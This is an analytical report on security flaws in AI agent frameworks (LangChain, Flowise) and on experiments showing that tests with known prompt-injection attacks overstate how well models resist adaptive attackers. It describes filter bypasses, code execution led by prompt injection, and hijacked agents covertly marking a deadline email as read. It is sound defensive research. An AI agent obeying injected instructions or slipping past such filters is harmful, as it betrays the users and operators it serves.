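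OSV's *LangChain Vulnerable to Template Injection via Attribute Access in Prompt Templates* (2026) explains that an attacker who could write the template could use such expressions to reach Python's internal data. The attacker gained little if the application filled the template's gaps with plain text, but chat message objects could lead to environment variables, where applications often keep their keys. GitHub published the flaw as CVE-2025-65106 on November 21, 2025, with a severity score of 8.3, according to MITRE's *LangChain Vulnerable to Template Injection via Attribute Access in Prompt Templates* (2025).

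This is template injection, not prompt injection. The attacker has to control the template, and the damage occurs in Python whether or not a model ever reads the result. If the developer wrote the template, a user can't exploit the flaw by typing a malicious question into the chatbot. The case is still useful for judging tests that replay known attacks, because if they give poor assurance here, the model's unpredictability can't be the cause.

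LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.80 and 1.0.7 by requiring every gap in an f-string template to contain a valid Python variable name and nothing else. That is an allowlist, the kind of rule Semantic Kernel adopted in place of its blocklist. It still left two holes, which LangChain described in April 2026 in the advisory for CVE-2026-40087. OSV's *LangChain has incomplete f-string validation in prompt templates* (2026) reproduces it:

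- Two template classes, DictPromptTemplate and ImagePromptTemplate, filled in f-string templates without running the check.
- The check looked at the variable's name but not at the formatting instructions that can follow it, such as the number of decimal places. Python allows further gaps inside those instructions and tried to evaluate them too.

The rule was sound, but LangChain had not applied it to every class or to every part of a template. The unchecked classes were the more serious problem, while the unchecked part of a template usually produced an error message instead of leaking anything. Versions 0.3.84 and 1.2.28 run the check in both classes, whether an application creates a template or loads a saved one. They also reject any placeholder inside the formatting instructions, but still allow ordinary formatting.

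GitHub scored the second flaw 5.3, or medium. The two scores use different versions of CVSS, but most of the drop comes from lower impact ratings, since the first flaw's ratings would still give about 8.2 under the older version. LangChain argues that few applications both let outsiders write templates and pass complex objects into them. This is reasonable, but it was just as true of the first flaw, and the two overlooked classes accepted the same kinds of expression.

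A regression test that gave the original malicious template to the original class would have passed after the November fix. Running the same test on every class that accepts f-string templates would probably have exposed the more serious hole, because two of those classes skipped the check. It could not have exposed the second hole, which needed a differently built template.

A more general test could have covered both attacks. A developer could generate many templates from Python's formatting rules, pass them to every template class, and fill the placeholders with an object that flags any read of its attributes. The test would fail if LangChain accepted a template that triggered the flag. The developer would need to know how Python formats text, but would not need to know about either attack.

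The April advisory doesn't mention CVE-2025-65106, so people who had patched in November couldn't learn from it that their fix was incomplete. The Python community's advisory database didn't add the first flaw until July 7, 2026, 228 days after the CVE record and three months after the second advisory. Its entry, which OSV reproduces, correctly lists 1.0.7 as the fixed version for that flaw but doesn't mention the later flaw, so someone who relied on it could have chosen a version with a known vulnerability.

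### An older LangChain series

LangChain had already needed a longer series of patches to PALChain, a component that asks a model to solve a problem by writing a Python program and then runs the program. CVE-2023-36258 recorded that the program could contain any code. CVE-2023-44467 describes a bypass of the fix for that flaw, and CVE-2024-27444 describes a bypass of the fix for CVE-2023-44467.

Each fix blocked a list of names in the program. The first list omitted one of Python's ways of loading a module. The second omitted several attributes that give access to Python's internals, the same kind of attribute that Semantic Kernel's maintainers later had to block. A test that replayed either earlier attack would have passed even though the next attack still worked.

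By the time of the second record, PALChain was in a separate package for experimental code. LangChain eventually warned in its notes on the component that the checks would not stop a sophisticated attacker and could not replace a proper sandbox. Flowise's developers built something very similar, and the warning would have been useful to them.

### Flowise's CSV agent

Flowise's CSV agent answers questions about a table of data. GCVE's *Flowise* (2026), a copy of the April advisory for CVE-2026-41264, explains how the agent worked in version 3.0.13. Flowise read the column names and data types from the file and sent them to a model with the user's question. The model replied with Python code that used pandas, a common library for handling tables. Flowise ran the code in Pyodide, a version of Python that runs inside JavaScript programs, and returned the answer.

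Flowise had two safeguards. The prompt told the model to write only table operations and warned that Flowise would reject anything else. These instructions had the same weakness as the protective instructions Google added after Guan's report. Flowise also checked the code against a list of forbidden patterns before running it. Researchers found code that did forbidden things without matching any pattern, and because there was no proper sandbox, that code could run commands on the server. Anyone who could send questions to the agent could carry out the attack, even without an account.

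The April record therefore already described a failed blocklist. Dre Cura and Nicholas Zubrisky of TrendAI Research had reported the flaw on February 26, according to Zero Day Initiative's *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, coordinates reports to vendors. Flowise published its advisory 54 days after the report and listed 3.1.0 as the fixed version.

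The advisory attributed the flaw to "the lack of proper sandboxing", but the fix did not add a sandbox. GitLab's *Flowise* (2026) reproduces the primary advisory for the next flaw, CVE-2026-70477, which researchers tested on version 3.1.1. Flowise still relied on a blocklist. A prompt injection could still lead the model to write code that bypassed the blocklist and ran without a sandbox. Flowise fixed this in version 3.1.3.

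The two CVE records have the same title, "Flowise: CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability", and the second doesn't refer to the first. A security team that had dealt with the April flaw could easily have mistaken the August alert for a duplicate. GitHub also gave the flaws different weakness labels, although the first label accurately describes both. It labelled the April flaw as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs (CWE-184) and the August flaw as code injection (CWE-94).

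MITRE's *Flowise* (2026), the CVE record for the second flaw, is also inconsistent about versions. Its description puts the fix in 3.1.3, but the field that scanners read lists only versions before 3.1.2 as affected. A scanner using that field would have reported version 3.1.2 as safe, as several sources did with Langflow 1.8.2.

Sources also disagree on the severity of the second flaw. GitHub scored it 9.5 under CVSS 4.0, and GitLab lists 9.0 under CVSS 3.1. *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026), an anonymous BugsToday blog post, gives 9.8 and attributes that score to the Zero Day Initiative. All three scores are critical, so the difference would rarely change what a user does. GitHub had scored the first flaw 9.2, as OSV's *Flowise* (2026) shows. The second scored higher only because GitHub rated the damage to other systems as high instead of none.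 Both attacks ran code on the same kind of server, so the increase probably reflects a different judgment by the scorer, not a worse flaw.

### Other ways past the same list

CVE-2026-70477 was one of several bypasses. On the same day, August 4, Flowise's maintainers disclosed CVE-2026-70470, in which look-alike Unicode characters got forbidden names past the filter. GitLab's other entry titled *Flowise* (2026) states that this "reopens" the flaw patched in April, along with a matching one in Flowise's agent for Airtable, an online database service. This wording is unusually helpful because it shows people who patched in April that they have to act again.

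CVE-2026-73487 followed nine days later. According to OSV's *Flowise before 3.1.3 Prompt Injection RCE via CSV Agent* (2026), the filter had not blocked certain pandas functions that an attacker could use to send data out of the system. This is a harder problem than a missing name because the agent has to run pandas code, so its developers can't forbid pandas altogether. They would have to judge every function in a large library that they don't maintain.

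Two other records concern code that a logged-in user, not the model, supplies to the CSV agent. In April, CVE-2026-41137, in another MITRE record titled *Flowise* (2026), covered code injection by such a user. In August, DevGuard's *CVE-2026-69256* (2026) reported that a list of forbidden constructs, meant to make user-supplied code safe, missed a pandas function that can run code. The list was probably the response to the April flaw, though neither record confirms this.

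The table compares the later records with the earlier ones. Its last column assumes a test that replays the attack from the first report against the code as it stood after the first fix.

| First and later record | What the first fix checked | What it missed | Days between records | Would the replay have revealed the later flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain: CVE-2025-65106, CVE-2026-40087 | Variable names in f-string templates | Two template classes, and gaps inside formatting instructions | 139 | Only the first hole, and only if run on every class |
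| Flowise: CVE-2026-41264, CVE-2026-70477 | Model-written code, against forbidden patterns | Harmful code that matched no pattern | 103 | No |
| Flowise: CVE-2026-41264, CVE-2026-70470 | The same | Forbidden names in look-alike characters | 103 | No |
| Flowise: CVE-2026-41264, CVE-2026-73487 | The same | Pandas functions missing from the list | 112 | No |
| Flowise: CVE-2026-41137, CVE-2026-69256 | User-supplied code, probably against forbidden constructs | A pandas function that can run code | 103 | Probably not |

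The number of days reflects publication timing more than how long the fixes held. Cura reported the second CSV agent flaw on April 23, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). The first advisory had come out two days earlier. The first CVE record, which listed 3.1.0 as safe, came out on the day the maintainers received Cura's report that the same component was still open to attack.

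Flowise's users then waited 103 days for the second advisory. Keeping the details private until then was normal coordinated disclosure. But the maintainers could have warned people not to give untrusted users access to the CSV agent without describing the bypass, since the April advisory had already disclosed the lack of a sandbox.

There are also fewer separate mistakes than records. The four records about model-written code describe different gaps in the filter, but a working sandbox would have contained most of the damage from all of them. If 3.1.3 only lengthened the filter's list, more records are likely. Users can't tell from the advisories what 3.1.3 does differently, so they can't tell whether Flowise has changed its approach.

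Flowise could test a sandbox without collecting filter bypasses. A developer would turn the filter off, run harmless code that tries to create a file or start a program on the server, and check that the sandbox blocks it. Judging by the advisories, version 3.1.1 would have failed this test.

SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI got past the command filters of 10 of the 11 open-source agents it surveyed, so Flowise's filter was not unusually bad.

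### The case for narrow fixes

Maintainers sometimes have good reason to release a fix that blocks only the reported attack, because a broader fix can break safe code. When LangChain added the f-string check to fix its template flaw, it also tightened its other two template formats as a precaution. For Jinja2, it blocked all access to object properties, which broke safe templates that developers had written themselves. LangChain withdrew the restriction in version 1.1.3 and went back to advising people to use Jinja2 only with templates they trust.

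The narrower f-string check remained. An upgrade that breaks working applications also harms security, because people who delay or skip it go without the urgent fix. Maintainers can reduce this risk by releasing the urgent fix on its own and the precautionary changes later.

A small change is also easier to review. Someone who adds one pattern to a list can show that it blocks the reported attack and affects little else, and a volunteer can check that in an evening. A sandbox affects how the software is installed, how fast it runs and what users can do with it, and it can have flaws of its own. CrewAI's central check on web addresses, a broad fix, needed another repair within months.

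A fast patch matters most when attackers are already using a particular exploit. Many of them copy published exploits without understanding them well enough to write new ones, so blocking the published version protects users while the maintainers work on a better fix. Even a partial fix would have helped Langflow's users, who came under attack within 20 hours.

This argument is weaker for the LangChain and Flowise flaws. When the first template flaw became public, CISA recorded no exploitation of it. For the second CSV agent flaw, CISA recorded a proof of concept but no attacks. As far as anybody knew, attackers were not yet using these flaws, so the maintainers had some time to look for related ones. LangChain could have searched its code for other classes that fill in f-string templates, which is a small job compared with building a sandbox.

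Narrow fixes also draw attention to what they leave out. A published patch shows exactly where the check is and what it detects, so a researcher's obvious next step is to try something it doesn't detect. Cura went back to the CSV agent after its first fix, and Srivastava found the Langflow flaw by studying an earlier repair. Attackers can do the same, and language models have made it easier to try many variations.

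OpenClaw handled its settings guard better, replacing the longer blocklist with an allowlist after what the version numbers suggest was three days. Flowise's maintainers could have called version 3.1.0 a similar stopgap and told users to isolate the CSV agent until a sandbox was ready. Instead, the advisory listed 3.1.0 as fixed, so a scanner would have stopped warning anyone who installed it.

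## Experiments on whether tests of known attacks predict resistance to new ones

The attacks that LangChain's and Flowise's first fixes missed became known through successive advisories. Several groups have measured the same problem directly in systems with a live model. They take a system that resists a fixed set of known attacks, let people or programs search for new ones, and compare the success rates. The new attacks have usually succeeded far more often.

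### One model, old attacks and new

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a study of "agent hijacking", its term for a type of indirect prompt injection. The institute tested agents running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel, Slack chats and banking. In each test, the agent had a legitimate task and came across planted instructions to do something harmful. The attack succeeded if the agent carried them out.

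The October version resisted known attacks much better than the version before it, and the strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks worked only 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then held a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The team developed new attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks it had set aside, where the strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the team had not used to develop them.

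Because the team set tasks aside, attacks tailored to particular tasks can't explain the increase. But the team practiced on the model it was testing, so the 81% applies to an attacker who can study the target beforehand, which is realistic for a model anyone can pay to use. The study covers only one model, now two years old, so its exact figures matter less than its design, which later studies have repeated on a larger scale.

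### Twelve defenses retested

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, letting the attacker adapt to each one and use plenty of computing power. Original evaluations of most of these defenses had found attack success rates near zero, but they typically used a fixed collection of attacks or automated attacks not designed for the defense. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

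At least two of the defenses deal with jailbreaks. The table shows automated results for seven that deal with prompt injection.

| Defense | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
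| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard | A separate model screens text for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens text for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching depend on wording in the prompt, as did the instructions Google added to Gemini CLI Action after Guan's report.

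These rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's own test procedure. They also tested only whether an attacker could beat a defense, not what resources that would take. A defense that takes a day of computing to beat will stop many casual attackers, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. But they don't consider a defense secure if an attacker can beat it with a day on a cluster of rented processors, and they are surely right about agents that hold valuable credentials.

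Automated attacks can also miss weaknesses that people find. On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favors the humans because there were many of them and only one program, but a real agent may also face many attackers.

### What transfers from one model to another

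Gray Swan, a security company, held a month-long public competition in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model was successfully attacked in every scenario. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%.

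The organizers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks as a fixed benchmark and ran it on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten attempts they succeeded in nearly all scenarios for most models. They also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. One attack, with minimal changes, worked in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

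A fixed set of known attacks can therefore predict failure well, because a model is weak if attacks not designed for it still break it. Resistance to the same set is much less informative, as Gray Swan's next large competition showed.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on that competition, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The rules were stricter, because in most scenarios the agent had to carry out the harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its reply. Of the attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes continued at a roughly constant rate, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

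Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Of these, the 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. The attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Testing Opus 4.5 with only the Qwen attacks would have produced a perfect score, even though people attacking Opus 4.5 directly had succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

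The public can download 95 of the attacks. Gray Swan considered these suitable for release because they all worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model. A developer who tries them on one of those closed models will therefore almost certainly find that none succeed. Gray Swan will run the full benchmark on request.

The fixed set broadly preserved the models' ranking. Opus 4.5 was strongest in both the competition and the reruns. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception because it had by far the worst rate in the competition but resisted the fixed set better than Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier did. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such comparisons can help people choose a model, which is probably right because that choice needs only a ranking. But a ranking doesn't show how often a model will fail against a determined attacker,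 which a maintainer needs to know when deciding whether to connect it to a shell.

Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Gray Swan now runs the competition regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, lists five rounds in 2026, the latest in August. It also describes a new three-week bug bounty for indirect prompt injection against production agents. The bounty could be more relevant to framework maintainers because participants attack the software around the model as well as the model itself.

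### Repeated attempts in system cards

Few system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model, have shown what happens when an attacker keeps trying. VentureBeat compared four developers using documents published up to May 2026, and only Anthropic gave results for repeated injection attempts. OpenAI gave a single score based on known attacks, Google published no injection test, and Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark without repeated attempts.

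Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, includes a fixed benchmark and tests with an automated attacker. The benchmark comes from Gray Swan's recent competitions and covers 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks, which were chosen because they transferred well between models. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most others.

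Anthropic reports benchmark scores only for models that were not targets in the competitions, because targeted models usually do worse. This makes comparisons between models fairer. Attackers had not practiced on Fable 5.1, so its 1.0% score measures resistance to attacks developed against other models.

Scores can also change when the benchmark changes. In August, TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, summarized coverage of an earlier Anthropic card that gave Claude Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% with 15 attempts on 28 scenarios. After Gray Swan's benchmark grew by nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the same model's rate was 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed how it ran the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. According to TechFeed, Gray Swan's benchmark had replaced the spring 2025 competition's benchmark, which Claude models had almost saturated.

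The automated attacker is a Gray Swan tool called Shade. Anthropic tested its models on 40 coding scenarios, giving Shade 200 attempts at each, and then repeated the test with a stronger version of Shade. Both versions had trained on the same scenarios. The table shows results with extended reasoning, or "thinking", switched on. The last column shows results with Anthropic's probes added, which check tool output for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

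| Model | Older Shade: attempts that succeeded | Older Shade: scenarios broken | Stronger Shade: attempts that succeeded | Stronger Shade: scenarios broken | Stronger Shade, with probes: attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |
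| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% |

The older test did not even predict how the models would rank against the stronger attacker. Opus 5 had the second-lowest rate against the older attacker and the highest against the stronger one. Someone who chose it over Fable 5.1 based on the older test would have picked the model that did worse against the stronger attacker.

Anthropic calls the stronger test "highly permissive" because real attackers don't usually know the exact scenario or get hundreds of attempts without anyone noticing, so 90.93% is not the share of real attacks that would succeed against Opus 5. Comparing the two attackers is still informative because the models and scenarios stayed the same. Anthropic also had no commercial reason to publish such an unflattering number.

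Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. In coding, attacks could still often succeed against a model that does only as well as Opus 5.

Most of Fable 5.1's coding results come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a filter for cybersecurity misuse flags a request. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests in the older Shade test and about 64% in the stronger one, and every successful attack in both tests was against it. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests in the stronger test and followed none of the injected instructions. It may be very resistant, but the filter had already diverted the requests that looked most dangerous.

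Opus 4.8 also did far worse against optimized attacks than against fixed ones. When it served as the fallback model, an attack succeeded once in 1,653 runs of the fixed benchmark. In the stronger Shade test, attacks succeeded in roughly nine out of ten of the requests it handled. The two tests used different scenarios, so this is not a controlled comparison.

### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose a developer replays one attack 300 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. For a rate of 1%, this gives:

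0.99^300 = 0.049

If an attack fails in all of about 300 runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 1%, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. When no run succeeds, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, so the developer would need about 3,000 runs without a success to lower it to 0.1%.

At a rate of 1%, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is:

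1 − 0.99^100 = 0.634

Even if an attack fails in all 300 test runs, the developer can't rule out that someone who sends it 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is seldom true of collections of different attacks and scenarios. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan benchmark in which attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Attacks probably succeeded within a few attempts in some scenarios and almost always failed in others.

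In CAISI's January 2025 study, the average attack success rate across five harmful tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. CAISI recommends looking at the tasks separately, because an average can hide a task with serious consequences. In its tests, getting the agent to run a malicious script was easy and highly damaging.

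Percentages are also less precise when a test has few scenarios. VentureBeat reports that, in a test where Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic used in its September version of the test. If this version also had 14, each scenario was worth about seven percentage points.

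None of this arithmetic covers attacks that the developer didn't test. Running one attack 300 times samples the model's randomness, so the 1% bound applies only to further runs of that attack on the same model version with the same settings. Testing a larger collection of attacks helps, but a statistical bound would then apply only to attacks drawn at random from the same source. Attackers don't choose at random, because they can study the defense and keep whatever works.

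An upper bound calculated from one attacker's failures can be correct for that attacker but not apply to a stronger one, as Claude Sonnet 5's results with thinking switched off show. The older version of Shade failed to break 36 of the 40 coding scenarios in 200 attempts each. If those attempts are treated as independent, 200 failures give an upper bound of about 1.5% on the success rate per attempt in each of those scenarios. The newer, stronger version broke all 40 scenarios, and 40.3% of its attempts succeeded.

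### Three tests and what each assures

Developers can run three kinds of test, and a pass means something different for each. They can replay an attack against a live model, replay a malicious tool call against the framework's code, or check a rule that should hold for any input text. One such rule is that no tool the model can call may write outside one folder.

| Test | What a pass assures | What it leaves open |
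|---|---|---|
| Replaying an attack against a live model | The attack's success rate is probably below a stated bound, for this model version and these settings | Other attacks, and the same attack after an update |
| Replaying a malicious tool call against ordinary code | This version of the code rejects this input | Other inputs, and how often the model would produce them |
| Checking a rule about what tools can do | The model can't cause this type of damage through the tools and conditions the test covers | Harm the rule permits, and tools or conditions the test missed |

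A recorded attack may also be unreliable when replayed against a live model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, many failed, even though nobody had fixed anything. On the more robust Claude and GPT models, the attacks succeeded again in at least half of the reruns. A developer who tries an attack once after a fix and sees it fail may have been lucky. It is better to measure the success rate on the unpatched version first. If the attack worked half the time there, five failures in a row after the fix would happen only about 3% of the time if the fix had no effect.

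Replaying a tool call against ordinary code avoids this uncertainty, but an attacker can still change the input, as researchers did with LangChain and Flowise.

A developer can check the folder rule by calling every tool the framework offers the model with a wide range of generated arguments, then looking for new or changed files outside the folder. The developer doesn't need any attack text, because they assume an attacker completely controls the model's output. They have to repeat the test when the tools change, but not when the model changes.

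The folder test can fail if its list of tools is incomplete, for instance because a user installs a plugin later or because nobody thought of a command-line tool as a way to write files. The test also covers only a sample of possible arguments, so the code could still mishandle an untested path. Having the operating system refuse writes outside the folder is safer, because the protection then doesn't depend on the framework interpreting every path correctly.

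The protection may also be missing where the agent runs. CrewAI's Code Interpreter fell back to a weaker environment when Docker was unavailable, so a test on a developer's machine with Docker running would have missed the problem. Developers need to test the protection in the real configuration, including when a component it relies on fails.

The hardest failure to fix is harm caused by actions the agent is allowed to take. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's normal work. In one scenario, an agent sorting a user's mail marked a message about an important contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it. The agent never left its folder or used a forbidden tool. A rule against marking mail as read would stop the attack but also keep the agent from doing its job. Asking the user to confirm every such action would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

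The experiments give rule checks only indirect support. All 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested depend on a model's behavior, either the agent's own or a detector's, so their failure is little evidence about limits enforced by ordinary code. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling it, but their competition did not measure how well such designs work. The argument for rules is still strong, but it rests on how software works rather than on a contest in which hundreds of people tried to get around them. An operating system that blocks a write will block it however persuasive the injected text is.

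### Why replay old attacks at all

Payload tests are still useful despite these results. Developers who rewrite a function can easily delete a check whose purpose they have forgotten, or undo a fix while merging two versions of the code. A stored attack will catch this the next time the tests run, and the failed test will identify which old flaw has come back. A general test with generated inputs might not produce the one input that matters. Replaying a tool call against ordinary code takes a fraction of a second, so projects have little reason not to keep a test for every flaw they have fixed.

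Replaying attacks against a live model costs more, but it can reveal changes that the framework's maintainers didn't make. In Anthropic's test of operating a graphical interface, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in five of 2,800 attempts with thinking on and in 100 with thinking off. If a developer turned thinking off to save money, replaying a fixed set of attacks before and after the change would probably show the increase.

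Such a change can happen without anyone choosing it. Gray Swan found that runs it had labelled "without thinking" for earlier system cards had used thinking, because a default setting in Anthropic's interface had changed. Security testers missed this, so an ordinary user of an agent framework could easily miss a similar change. Replays may not reveal what changed, but a sudden jump in the success rate is a good reason to investigate.

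A fixed set of attacks is also the best way to compare versions of a model. Of Gray Swan's fixed attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Since the attacks were the same, the difference comes from the models. Opus 5's two benchmark scores can't be compared as directly. Developers who want to track progress and look for new weaknesses need to keep the old set unchanged and report results on new attacks separately.

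Which attacks a test includes matters as much as how many. The way attacks transferred between models in Gray Swan's competition suggests that a small set that succeeded against a robust model can be more useful than a large set that succeeded against a weak one.

The number of runs should depend on what the developer wants to detect. If an update raised an attack's success rate from almost nothing to 1%, 300 replays would show at least one success about 95% of the time, but ten replays would show one less than 10% of the time. Replaying every stored attack 300 times after each small code change would take too many model calls. A project could run the tests of ordinary code after each change and save the live replays for releases, new model versions and changes to the model's settings.
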